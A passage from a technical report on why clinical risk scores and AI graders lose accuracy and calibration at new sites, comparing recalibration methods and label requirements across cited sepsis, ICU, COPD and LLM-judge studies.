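The new version ranked patients much better than the old one did in the early Michigan studies, but comparing its AUROC with the earlier 0.63 exaggerates the improvement. When Wong and colleagues ran the old version on the same patients as the new one, its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84, so some of the apparent gain came from a different definition of sepsis and a different mix of patients. The new version still did better than the old one at every site.

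It also depended less on what doctors had already noticed. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis), the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

The study can't show how much of the improvement came from local training, because the new version also had a different algorithm and no site in the study ran it without local training. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version without local training at three hospitals near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86, within the range of the four locally trained systems. This suggests that the new model can rank patients well without local training. But the patients and some details of the method were different, so the result doesn't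 rule out a benefit from it.

Moor and colleagues provided more direct evidence by testing a different sepsis model across international sites. Its AUROC was 0.84 at the hospitals that supplied the training data and 0.76 at other hospitals. Further training on a small local sample improved results at the new hospitals, though not to the original level.

### What local training left unsolved

Even after local training, the same score meant different things at different sites. In the table above, the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected, or send many more alerts.

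Dutta and colleagues found that calibration also remained poor. They trained the second version on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in New England, and tested it on 198,494 later ones. The scores run from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. When the researchers treated the scores as probabilities, the average gap between the stated and observed risk (the expected calibration error) was 0.05, or 5 percentage points. This was larger than the average risk, since only 2.9% of patients had sepsis.

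The choice of sepsis definition also mattered within this one hospital group. The researchers compared the same scores with three standard definitions: Sepsis-3, which is common in research and was used in training; SEP-1, the basis for hospital quality reports; and the Adult Sepsis Event, a public health measure.

| Definition | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
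| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11% |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 7% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 6% |

The model ranked patients best under the SEP-1 definition of sepsis, but fewer patients met that definition than met Sepsis-3, so a smaller share of its alerts were correct. A hospital that compares its AUROC with a published one therefore needs to check that both were calculated using the same definition of sepsis.

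Comparing accuracy across studies also requires checking which patients each study included. About two-thirds of the Mass General Brigham encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home. Few of them had sepsis, and they were easy to rank below the seriously ill. With the same model at the same hospital, the AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

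### Counting patients or counting alerts

A model can also have a good AUROC when evaluated by patient but perform poorly on individual alerts. The usual method takes each patient's highest score before sepsis begins, or the highest score of the whole stay if the patient never develops sepsis. This tests whether the model ever flags the right patients. But a nurse has to respond to each alert as it comes, without knowing whether a higher score will follow.

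Tuttle and colleagues measured how well the scores predicted sepsis, first by patient and then by hour. By patient, the AUROC was 0.86, and 14.5% of those flagged had sepsis. For the hourly measure, they tested at each hour in hospital whether a patient's recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, and only 4% of alerts were correct, or 24 false alarms for each correct one.

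Many hospitals silence further alerts for a while after the first, to reduce the burden on staff. When the researchers simulated an eight-hour silence, the average AUROC dropped to 0.53. They think early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have come closer to the start of sepsis. Recalibrating the scores would not fix this, because the problem comes from how the hospital uses them.

Other studies of individual scores found a smaller drop. Dutta and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.84 for predicting sepsis within eight hours. Local training may explain part of the difference, but Tuttle and colleagues also used a harder test. They compared patients who had been in hospital for the same length of time, so the higher rate of sepsis soon after arrival could not improve the model's result.

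Alerts can still be useful when their accuracy falls short of the vendor's figures. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers two children's emergency departments where accuracy fell short in this way. After the alerts began, children with sepsis received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average. Antibiotics came about 10 minutes sooner, a borderline result, and the fall in deaths from 6% to 4% was not statistically significant. The study compared the periods before and after the alerts began, so other changes at the hospitals could explain some of the improvement.

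### A model that travelled well

Duke University in North Carolina built a sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, from 2014 and 2015 patient records and has used it in routine care since 2018. The model is a recurrent neural network, which suits data that arrive over time. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio, on 205,005 emergency encounters from 2020 and 2021 involving 101,584 patients.

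Duke is a large academic centre, while two of Summa's four emergency departments are not attached to a hospital. The Summa test data were also at least four years newer and included the first two years of the COVID pandemic. Despite these differences, the AUROC at the four departments ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. The researchers report several AUROCs for Duke, between 0.83 and 0.94, so the model ranked patients at least about as well at Summa.

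An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives results for each alert threshold. The table shows the results for a threshold of 0.6 at every site.

| Emergency department | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 3.8% | 0.919 | 84% | 20% |
| Barberton | 3.7% | 0.906 | 82% | 19% |
| Wadsworth | 1.9% | 0.928 | 86% | 18% |
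| Green | 1.0% | 0.960 | 91% | 13% |

One threshold caught a similar share of cases at all four departments, so Summa would not need a separate one for each. The classifier ranked patients best at the Green department, but the share of correct alerts was lowest there because sepsis was rarest.

The study reports no calibration figures, but the alerts show that the scores are not probabilities. If they were, at least 90% of the alerts at a threshold of 0.9 would be right, but at Akron City, 26% were followed by sepsis within the 12 hours the researchers allowed. Moving the model from Duke may not have caused this gap, since the scores could be just as far off there. Summa could use the model for alerts as it is, but would need to recalibrate it before telling a doctor that a patient had a 90% risk.

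One possible reason this model stayed so accurate at new sites is the definition of sepsis. Valan and colleagues counted patients as septic if they had abnormal vital signs, signs of organ damage and an order for a blood culture. Only the blood culture order depends directly on a doctor's decision. Many of the same vital signs and blood tests are inputs to the model, so the link between inputs and outcome is partly built into the definition. That link should change less from site to site than it would if billing codes defined sepsis.

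The patient mix may also have raised the AUROC. Like the Mass General Brigham study, this one included many emergency patients who were not seriously ill, which tends to increase the score. The second version of Epic's model reached 0.92 at MetroHealth, also in Ohio, so Sepsis Watch is not clearly the better model. Most of the study's authors worked at Duke or at a company involved in the test, and they used past records instead of live alerts. The result is still strong evidence that a model can rank patients by risk as well at a new site as it did before, without local training.

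### Which causes can a recalibration repair?

These studies suggest five reasons why a classifier's performance changes between sites. Several can occur together, and the same drop in AUROC can have different causes.

| Cause | Example | Can a recalibration repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Sepsis was almost four times as common at Akron City as at Green | Yes for the probabilities, but it does not remove false alarms |
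| Case mix | AUROC was 0.89 for all patients at Mass General Brigham and 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department | Not the ranking |
| Outcome definition | The same scores had an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 | Only if the two definitions rank cases in the same order |
| Data recording | Some patients had no blood count in their first hour | Not if the information is missing |
| Local practice | The first Epic model relied on doctors' orders | Sometimes, until the practice changes |

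None of the studies tested reoffending scores or content filters, so they do not show how often those tools fail at a new site. The same causes of failure can affect them, though, and some hypothetical examples show what recalibration would do.

Suppose a developer builds a reoffending score in a district where 20% of released defendants are arrested again within two years. A second district, where the rate is 10%, adopts the score. If the difference is pure label shift, meaning that reoffenders have the same mix of characteristics in both districts and so do non-reoffenders, then adjusting the odds for the new base rate fully corrects the score. A stated risk of 40% becomes about 23%. A judge relying on the original score would overestimate the defendant's risk.

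Recalibration does not make the tool better at choosing people. If the court gives extra supervision to the 10% of defendants with the highest scores, it will pick the same people before and after recalibration. Similarly, if MetroHealth still wants its sepsis alerts to catch 60% of cases, it will flag the same patients, and about 80% of the alerts will still be false. Accurate probabilities may lead the hospital to choose a different threshold, but it can only reduce false alarms by missing more cases.

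Differences in case mix are harder to correct, because real models leave out some predictors of risk. Wong and colleagues think Epic's model is better at detecting infections that start before admission than those that start in hospital. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Recalibration could correct the average predicted risk at Michigan, but the model would still have trouble identifying patients who became ill on the wards. It would need better inputs or further training to do that.

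When two sites define the outcome differently, whether recalibration works depends on how the definitions differ. A filter might be trained on a platform that removes all insults, then used on one that removes only severe ones. If the filter gives severe insults higher scores, recalibration can work. A post with a 60% chance of removal on the first platform might have a 20% chance on the second. But if the second platform allows insults and bans false medical advice, the filter ranks posts by the wrong quality. Recalibration would then give nearly every post the same probability, as it would for patients at hospital A.

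Problems with data recording often require fixing the data. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the second version's scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores are unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Recalibration cannot correct scores that the hospital has to discard, but faster blood tests would help. Steady errors are easier to handle, because recalibration can lower the scores if one laboratory's readings always run high and raise every patient's score by a similar amount.

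Local practice can change both the inputs and the outcome. Suppose a court starts texting reminders to defendants awaiting trial. If the reminders halve everyone's odds of missing a hearing, a score for that risk still ranks defendants in the right order, and recalibration fixes the probabilities. But reminders would probably help forgetful defendants more than those who intend to stay away. If the score does not distinguish these groups, its ranking may get worse, and the court would need new information about the defendants as well as new probabilities.

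## How is an individual score recalibrated?

The best sepsis models ranked patients well, but their scores did not match patients' actual risks. To recalibrate such a score, a site chooses a type of curve that converts each original score p into a corrected score p′, then fits the curve to its local labels. A more flexible curve can fix more kinds of error but needs more labels. The table lists the main choices, roughly from least to most flexible.

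| Correction | Formula | Numbers to fit | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept shift | log-odds(p′) = a + log-odds(p) | 1 | Everyone's odds are wrong by the same factor |
| Temperature scaling | log-odds(p′) = log-odds(p) / T | 1 | Scores are too extreme or too timid, but right at 50% |
| Logistic recalibration (Platt scaling) | log-odds(p′) = a + b × log-odds(p) | 2 | The error follows a straight line in log-odds |
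| Beta calibration | log-odds(p′) = a + b × ln(p) − c × ln(1−p) | 3 | High and low scores may need different amounts of stretching |
| Isotonic regression | Any staircase that never goes down | One per step | A higher score never means a lower risk |
| Refitting the model | A new coefficient for every input | One per input, plus one | The model has the right inputs |

### Moving the threshold or the intercept

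A hospital that uses a score only to trigger alerts may not need any of these formulas, because it can move the alert threshold instead. If its nurses can check 30 patients a day, it can choose the threshold from unlabelled scores. If it wants to catch 60% of sepsis cases, it needs labels so that staff can look up the scores of past patients with sepsis and find the value that 60% of them reached. With only 20 such patients, the share caught in future could easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Moving the threshold also doesn't make the scores more accurate as probabilities.

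An intercept shift of *a* changes the probabilities by multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor, eᵃ. The site chooses *a* so that the average corrected score equals the share of positive cases among its labels.

In *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts a lung inflammation caused by radiotherapy. They fitted it to 580 patients at one Chinese cancer centre and tested it on 100 patients at another. The AUROC was 0.708 at the first centre and 0.718 at the second, so the model ranked patients by risk about equally well at both. But the calibration intercept at the second centre was −1.043, so the predicted risks there were much too high.

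A stated risk of 40% equals odds of 0.667. Multiplying by e^−1.043, or 0.352, gives odds of 0.235, which is a risk of 19%. The AUROC would stay at 0.718.

Chen and colleagues left the model uncorrected at the second centre, where there were few cases for fitting a shift. With n labels and a base rate of π, the standard error of the shift, a, is at least about 1/√(nπ(1−π)). For 100 patients, 25 of them with pneumonitis, that is 0.23, so the corrected value for a 40% score could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 27%. The uncorrected model's Brier score was 0.207, worse than the 0.188 from giving every patient a 25% risk. Recalibration might reverse that result, but the researchers did not test this.

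An intercept shift is enough only if the calibration slope is close to 1. *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* describes a score for sick children that overstated risk at two hospitals. The researchers shifted the intercept by −1.5 at one and −1.3 at the other. The shifted scores passed a standard calibration test at the hospital with a slope of 1.00 but still failed it at the hospital with a slope of 0.72.

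### Curves with more freedom

Logistic recalibration adjusts the slope as well. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* (Brown, Malin and Davis, 2026) tested a model that predicts death in intensive care. For one group of hospitals in the US Northeast, the calibration line had an intercept *a* of −0.84 and a slope *b* of 0.51. Recalibrating with that line would turn a stated 80% into 47%, 50% into 30% and 10% into 12%. An intercept shift alone could not lower the high scores and raise the low ones, because it moves every score in the same direction.

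Logistic recalibration can also correct for an artificial base rate. Researchers studying a rare disease often choose how many patients with and without it to include, so their model's scores don't reflect how rare it is. *Comparison of Bayesian approaches for developing prediction models in rare disease* describes this correction for a model of an inherited type of diabetes. The original model's scores were the only input to a second regression, which was fitted to a sample that represented the real population.

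Temperature scaling is common in machine learning. With T = 2, a 90% score becomes 75% and a 10% score becomes 25%, while 50% stays the same. It suits classifiers with many classes because one number adjusts all the probabilities without changing which class is most likely. But it can't correct a wrong base rate. For the Northeast hospitals, using b without a would turn 80% into 67%, while the full correction gives 47%.

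Beta calibration can adjust high and low scores by different amounts. With a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0.5, a score of 90% falls to 74%, while a score of 10% barely changes. This would suit a model that overestimates high risks but estimates low ones correctly.

Isotonic regression sorts the labelled cases by score and merges neighbours whenever their outcomes are out of order. Suppose six patients, from lowest to highest score, turn out to be healthy, healthy, ill, healthy, ill and ill. The third and fourth are out of order, so both get their average, 50%. The corrected risks are then 0%, 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%. The 0% and 100% values are unreliable because they come from only six patients. With thousands of labels, the corrected risks, which rise in steps, can follow almost any true curve.

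*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compares a straight line with a small neural network for correcting marks from 1 to 5. The AI grader was simulated, and its errors followed a curve that no straight line could fit. With 100 labels, the two methods had similar average errors, and the line reproduced the overall distribution of marks better. With 1,500 labels, the network's average error was 0.32 marks, compared with 0.36 for the line. The reference marks came from GPT-4, so the test shows how the number of labels affects the choice of method, but not how closely either method would match human marks.

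### How many labels does each correction need?

A site can influence two parts of a correction's expected squared error, bias and variance. Bias is the error that would remain even with unlimited labels because the correction curve has the wrong shape. Variance is the error from fitting chance patterns in the sample. A simple correction has low variance but may have a large bias, and a flexible one has the opposite problem.

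The number of positive cases usually matters more than the number of patients. A hospital with 1,000 labelled patients and a 2% base rate has only 20 positive cases. The standard error of an intercept shift is then about 0.23, roughly the same as with the 100 pneumonitis patients.

The slope is often harder to estimate. Its standard error is roughly 1/(s√(nπ(1−π))), where s is the standard deviation of the scores in log-odds. If s is 0.5, the same 1,000 patients give a standard error of about 0.45, so a hospital whose true slope is 1 could plausibly estimate a slope as low as 0.1 or as high as 1.9. Classifiers that barely separate patients have a small s, so they need the most labels to estimate the slope.

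Refitting the whole model needs even more labels. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* tested refitting with samples of 250 people from four survey years. A typical sample contained only 19 to 27 people who had attempted suicide. Compared with leaving the old score unchanged, refitting lowered the median AUROC by about 0.04 in every year and made the Brier score worse.

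In *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts death within five years of diagnosis. In North East England, where they had only 235 recent patients, the existing model did better than one fitted to those patients alone. The locally fitted model had an AUROC of 0.73 and a calibration slope of 0.29, after adjustment for testing it on the same data used to fit it. The existing model had an AUROC of 0.79 and a slope of 1.01. Its average prediction was already right in that region, and recalibrating it did no harm.

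In London the same kind of model predicted that 25% of patients would die, but 19% did. An intercept shift fitted to 1,492 patients removed nearly all of this error. The researchers measured that improvement on the same patients they used for fitting, again with a statistical adjustment. In a stricter test, they fitted the shift to patients diagnosed from 2010 to 2012 and tested it on patients diagnosed later. The average error fell from 3 percentage points to just under 1.

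### Correcting with few or no labels

The base-rate adjustment from the two-hospital example, known as the prior adjustment, is an intercept shift that needs no individual labels:

odds(p′) = odds(p) × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

For example, a score of 50% at a base rate of 20% becomes 17% at a base rate of 5%. The adjustment assumes pure label shift and calibrated original scores. A site can get its own base rate from a disease registry or a small random sample.

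The prior adjustment can leave a score too high, as the pneumonitis study suggests. The base rate was 31% at the first centre and 25% at the second, so the adjustment would lower a stated 40% to 33%, but the measured calibration error implied 19%. Unless the small sample was misleading, the centres must have differed in something other than the base rate.

A site that doesn't know its base rate can estimate it from unlabelled scores with expectation-maximisation (EM). The method starts with the old base rate and takes the average score at the new site as its next estimate. It then applies the prior adjustment to every score with that estimate and averages again, repeating until the estimate stops changing.

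The two hospitals from the start of the report provide a simple test. At the first hospital, an alert meant a 67% risk and no alert meant a 5% risk. At the second, 114 of 1,000 patients triggered an alert, so the average score was 12%. Adjusting the scores to a 12% base rate lowers their average to 9%. Using that 9% as the new base rate gives 7%, and further rounds eventually settle at 2%, which is the second hospital's true base rate under label shift.

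Under covariate shift, however, the first estimate of 12% would have been right, and every later step would have made the estimate worse. Even under label shift, the EM estimate of 2% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 patients, because the number of alerts varies by chance.

Importance weighting is a method for covariate shift. It reuses labelled cases from the old site but gives more weight to those that resemble cases at the new one:

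weight for input x = share of cases like x at the new site / share of cases like x at the old site

Analysts often estimate these weights by training a classifier to tell the two sites' cases apart, then refit the model or the correction to the weighted cases. If 10% of a general practice's patients have diabetes and every patient at the new clinic does, the practice's diabetic patients get a weight of 10 and its other patients get 0, so the refit uses only a tenth of the practice's patients.

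Importance weighting helps when a model is too simple to be accurate for every kind of patient, because it makes the model fit best for the kinds the new site has. It requires the old site to have enough cases of every kind found at the new one.

### Can small hospitals borrow labels?

Small hospitals often belong to networks, so they could share labels. Brown and colleagues studied a network in Tennessee that uses the LACE+ index, a score for the risk of death or unplanned readmission within 30 days. They compared the number of labels that published guidelines require for logistic recalibration with the average number available each year.

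| Hospital | AUROC | Labels needed | Labels available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban academic centre | 0.63 | 14,244 | 42,303 |
| First rural hospital | 0.68 | 16,461 | 3,187 |
| Second rural hospital | 0.56 | 15,299 | 905 |

The label requirements are probably so high because LACE+ distinguishes only weakly between high-risk and low-risk patients, which makes the slope hard to estimate. Under the same guidelines, the intensive care model, which had an AUROC of about 0.8 or more, needed between 3,400 and 7,000 labels.

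The researchers fitted each correction to one year's patients and tested it on the next year's. A correction fitted at the urban centre left the rural hospitals worse calibrated than the centre. Pooling all the labels hardly changed this, because 88% to 97% of them came from the urban centre. Local corrections brought the rural hospitals closer to ideal calibration on average, but the results varied more from year to year.

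Brown and colleagues also compared these options for the intensive care model, using groups of hospitals of similar size. The table shows how far the calibration intercept was from 0 and the slope from 1, so lower values are better.

| Hospital group | Main group's correction | Pooled correction | Local correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast, group 1 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Northeast, group 2 | 1.07 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
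| Northeast, group 3 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| South, group 1 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| South, group 2 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| South, group 3 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

Which correction worked best didn't depend only on the number of labels. The third group in the South had 3,242 labels, more than any Northeast group in the table, yet its local correction was by far the worst of its three options. The main group's correction already worked well there, so a local fit had little bias to remove and mostly added variance. In the Northeast, the main group's correction was so far off that even a noisy local fit was an improvement.

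One way to make up for missing labels is to copy existing patients until they reach the required number. Copies contain no new information, and in the intensive care test this gave almost the same results as using the original patients once. Another way is to generate artificial patients with neural networks. For the third group in the South, the best of these methods reduced the error from 0.77 to 0.39, but pooling the real labels reduced it to 0.16.

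In *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026) simulated a site that could borrow data from another population. In the runs below, the two populations differed in their mix of patients, their base rate and the effect of one predictor. The local sample was just large enough, by published guidelines, to fit its own model. The table shows the calibration slope over 200 runs.

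| Method | Median slope | Range covering 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| New model from local data only | 0.73 | 0.54–0.95 |
| Borrowed model, intercept shift | 0.75 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Borrowed model, logistic recalibration | 1.00 | 0.74–1.29 |
| Importance weighting with local labels | 0.81 | 0.69–0.93 |

The intercept shift gave results that varied little but were consistently wrong, because it can't change the slope. Logistic recalibration was right on average but varied much more. Importance weighting fell in between, and the researchers recommend it for sites that don't know which kind of shift they face.

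That recommendation has limits. When the simulated populations barely overlapped, the weights on the borrowed patients fell to zero and the method did no better than using local data alone. In the study of COPD patients in North East England, the method gave a calibration slope of 0.77, while simple recalibration of the existing model worked well. Some of the same researchers also developed the method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

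### Partial pooling

A network does not have to choose between one correction for everyone and a separate one for each site. Partial pooling estimates a correction for each site, then moves it towards the network's average. For an intercept shift, the estimate is

a = w × local estimate + (1 − w) × network average

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true shifts across sites and s is the standard error of the local estimate. Suppose the network average is 0, τ is 0.5, and a small hospital estimates a shift of −1.0 with a standard error of 0.5. Then w is 0.5 and the hospital uses −0.5. With four times as many labels, the standard error would halve, w would rise to 0.8, and the hospital would use −0.8. Weather services made a similar compromise when they pooled stations into regions, but here the amount of pooling depends on how much data each site has.

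Sites may need separate intercepts more than separate slopes. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* examined a risk model at 19 centres of a medical trial. The standard deviation across centres was 0.82 for the intercept and 0.16 for the slope. For patients with the same score, the odds of the outcome were therefore more than twice as high at a centre with an intercept one standard deviation above average as at an average centre. As expected, the partially pooled estimates varied less between centres and had narrower margins of error than estimates made separately for each centre.

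Giving each site its own intercept can also improve ranking across a network. *Prediction models for clustered data* found that including each site's intercept in its patients' predictions improved overall discrimination and average calibration within sites. Patients at high-risk sites move up in the ranking relative to patients elsewhere, as in the earlier example of a hospital with two wards.

*Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels* (Li and Yang, 2026) estimates how much it helps to share a correction curve across questions when one model answers many yes-or-no questions, each needing its own correction. It measures error as the extra Brier score over a perfect correction. By its rough estimates for 300 questions with 16 labels each, fitting a separate curve for each question gives an error of about 0.16. Learning one shared curve from all the labels gives an error of about 0.0035,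 and fitting a separate offset for each question adds at most about 0.06 to that.

The theory also suggests skipping the offset when a question's true curve is close enough to the shared one. Skipping it adds an error of up to the square of the largest gap between the two curves, while estimating it adds an error of about 1/n, where n is the number of labels. With 16 labels, the two errors are equal at a gap of 25 percentage points. These figures leave out constant factors, so they are only rough guides. The theory also assumes that higher scores always mean higher probabilities and that every question has the same distribution of scores.

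Li and Yang found that a network should decide how strongly to pool by testing on labels from all the questions together. Choosing separately for each question from a handful of labels can be much worse. Morandi describes the same approach for AI graders, with a separate straight line for each marking rubric. The line for a new rubric with only five labels draws on the other rubrics. But the study's experiment used only one rubric, so it did not test pooling across rubrics.

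Full pooling is riskier when sites or tasks differ. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) used a shared correction for tasks with as few as 20 to 40 labels each. The shared correction helped considerably when the AI made the same kinds of errors on every task, but when the errors differed, the method had little protection against a poor correction.

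### Using more than the score

MOS equations can include cloud cover as well as the model's temperature forecast. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, do something similar for AI graders. Their method, Bridge, assumes that an AI's rating depends on how much people would like an answer, plus other features such as its length. For a yes-or-no rating, the correction becomes

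log-odds(human says yes) = a + b × [log-odds(AI says yes) − γ₁x₁ − γ₂x₂ − …]

Each x is a feature of the answer, and each γ is the effect of that feature on the AI's rating beyond its effect on people. Without the features, the formula is logistic recalibration. Suppose b is 1 and an AI grader rates two answers equally, but one is longer, and the difference in length makes γx −0.54. The formula then gives the longer answer a 63% chance of being the one people prefer.

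The researchers tested six AI graders on two sets of human ratings and fitted the corrections to 20 to 320 labels. Even without features, Bridge improved accuracy, calibration and log loss over the raw ratings, and did at least as well as an ordinary logistic regression on the AI's probabilities. Adding features could improve predictions further, but most of the gain came without them.

The features can also show how a grader differs from people. All six graders gave longer answers lower ratings than people did. Other researchers had found that AI graders prefer long answers, and Maia Polo and colleagues think their own result differs because they compared individual answers instead of whole systems' average scores. A site that copied a published length correction could therefore make its ratings worse, so it should check the direction of the error on its own labels.

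A site can also combine the verdicts of several graders. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compares two ways of turning the verdicts of seven AI graders into one probability. A simple combination averages the verdicts or gives each grader a weight. A full table has a separate probability for every pattern of verdicts. If each grader can choose answer A, answer B or a tie, seven graders can produce 3⁷, or 2,187, patterns, and most sites would have no labels for many of them.

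Across four datasets and various numbers of labels, the best simple combination had a lower squared error than the best table in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. On one dataset with 300 labels for fitting, the error was 0.186 for the combination and 0.203 for the table. On another with 400 labels, the errors were almost equal, at 0.232 and 0.233.

A table works better than a weighted average when the meaning of one verdict depends on the others, because a weighted average can't represent that relationship, however many labels it has. Zhu and colleagues created artificial data in which the right answer depended on the exact combination of six graders' verdicts. The table's error was 0.224 with only 16 labels and fell to 0.061 once there were enough labels to cover every combination.

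The label counts in these comparisons include only the labels used for fitting. On the dataset with 300 labels for fitting, the researchers used another 100 to rank the graders and 100 more to choose between candidate combinations. They suggest using about a quarter of the labels for ranking, half for fitting and a quarter for choosing. A site with 200 labels would then have only about 100 to fit the correction.

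## Do AI graders stay accurate on a new task?

A language model can mark maths answers, essays and computer code without separate training for each, so people often use the same AI grader for very different work. Each new task, course or exam counts as a new site for the grader.

A grader's output can be a verdict (such as "correct" or "answer A is better"), a mark on a scale, or a stated confidence, such as a 0.8 chance that an answer is right. The local ground truth for an essay is usually an examiner's mark. For code, it can be the results of unit tests, which automatically check whether a program gives the right output. For a business document, it may be a rating from people who do that kind of work.

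An AI grader's verdicts can be very accurate when the right answer is clear. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people checked Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts on 400 short answers from five datasets that supply a reference answer. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was at least 0.93 between Gemini and each person, and 0.95 between the two people. A site with questions like these may need no correction. Stated confidence and marks are harder to get right because their numerical values matter too.

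### Can a grader borrow a correction from another task?

Afrin and Shihab tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. Small language models answered 40 questions in each of eight areas, including maths, computer code, summaries and common misconceptions. AI graders received each question, a reference answer and the model's answer, then gave the probability that the model's answer was correct. Fixed rules, such as unit tests for code, determined which answers were correct.

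Each transfer applied one grader's correction from one task to another. The main test used eight graders and 56 ordered pairs of tasks, which gave 448 transfers. Five more graders added 280, and repeating the main test with answers from a different model added another 448, for a total of 1,176 transfers across thirteen graders.

The table shows the primary transfers. Platt scaling is another name for logistic recalibration. The last column gives the share of transfers in which the correction worsened the Brier score.

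| Correction | Labels used for fitting | Average Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.414 | – |
| Platt scaling | 24 from another task | 0.362 | 34% |
| Platt scaling with importance weighting | 24 from another task | 0.362 | 34% |
| Platt scaling with EM adjustment | 24 from another task | 0.437 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from another task | 0.267 | 13% |
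| Temperature scaling | 168 from seven other tasks | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new task | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new task | 0.243 | 9% |

The most quoted comparison, 34% harmful corrections against 9%, is between Platt scaling without local labels and temperature scaling with them, so it combines two changes. Local labels alone cut the share of harmful corrections from 34% to 12% for Platt scaling, but only from 13% to 9% for temperature scaling. Switching from Platt to temperature scaling therefore helped about as much as using local labels.

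Platt scaling probably did poorly on new tasks because its intercept carries over the old task's base rate. In a fifth of the fits, the slope also fell almost to zero, so the correction gave every answer nearly the same probability. If 90% of answers were right on the old task and only 20% are right on the new one, a correction that gives every answer a 90% probability has a Brier score of 0.65 on the new task. Temperature scaling has no intercept, so it can't carry over the old base rate in this way.

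The uncorrected graders were also so overconfident that almost any correction that moved their scores towards 50% helped. Their average Brier score was 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by stating 50% for every answer. The best correction in the table reached only 0.243, so it mostly stopped the scores from misleading people without making them informative, because the graders' average AUROC was only 0.61.

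Better graders gained less from a borrowed correction. Four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had an uncorrected Brier score of 0.299, and borrowed Platt scaling made 55% of their transfers worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model in the test, had an uncorrected score of 0.232. Borrowed Platt scaling raised its average error by 0.052, while Platt scaling with 16 local labels lowered it by 0.052 and never made it worse.

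A more accurate grader is not always better calibrated. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), larger models were more accurate on all three datasets, but their calibration improved only in some cases. Their confidence scores also bunched near the top of the scale.

The main result held when Afrin and Shihab used answers from the second model, with borrowed Platt scaling doing harm in 24% of transfers and local temperature scaling in 5%. It also held when they divided the questions in ten different ways. But with 40 questions per task, results for single transfers are unreliable. The margins of error in the primary test are also wide, running from 18% to 48% for borrowed Platt scaling and from 0% to 24% for local temperature scaling. Twelve of the thirteen graders were small by current standards, all the questions were in English, and the rules for judging summaries and misconceptions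 were imperfect.

*Human-Residual Steering* (2026) reports a similar pattern for human ratings on a five-point scale. Its method, which adds a small trained layer to the grader, had an average error of 0.47 when fitted on the target dataset and 0.85 when fitted on a different one. A simpler correction of the grader's output probabilities transferred better, with an error of 0.73. Corrections transferred almost perfectly between two closely related criteria, the fluency and consistency of the same summaries. With 100 labels from the target dataset, the simpler correction did nearly as well as with all the available labels.

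### Why the unlabelled answers did not help

Importance weighting and the EM adjustment both use unlabelled cases from the new site. Afrin and Shihab first checked them on artificial shifts that met each method's assumptions, and both worked. Under a strong covariate shift, importance weighting lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, as low as with the true weights. Under label shift, EM lowered it from 0.233 to 0.214.

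On the real tasks, importance weighting failed because it relies on old cases that resemble the new ones, and maths problems, for example, look little like requests to summarise a conversation. In the typical transfer between tasks, a classifier could tell the two tasks' questions apart perfectly. The old cases were all about equally unlike the new ones, so they received almost equal weights, and weighting barely changed the correction.

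EM failed because the tasks differed by more than label shift. If a grader gives high scores to wrong answers on the new task, EM raises its estimate of the share of right answers, which pushes those scores even higher. In the repeat with the second model's answers, EM made 59% of transfers worse.

### Why the accuracy gap predicted little

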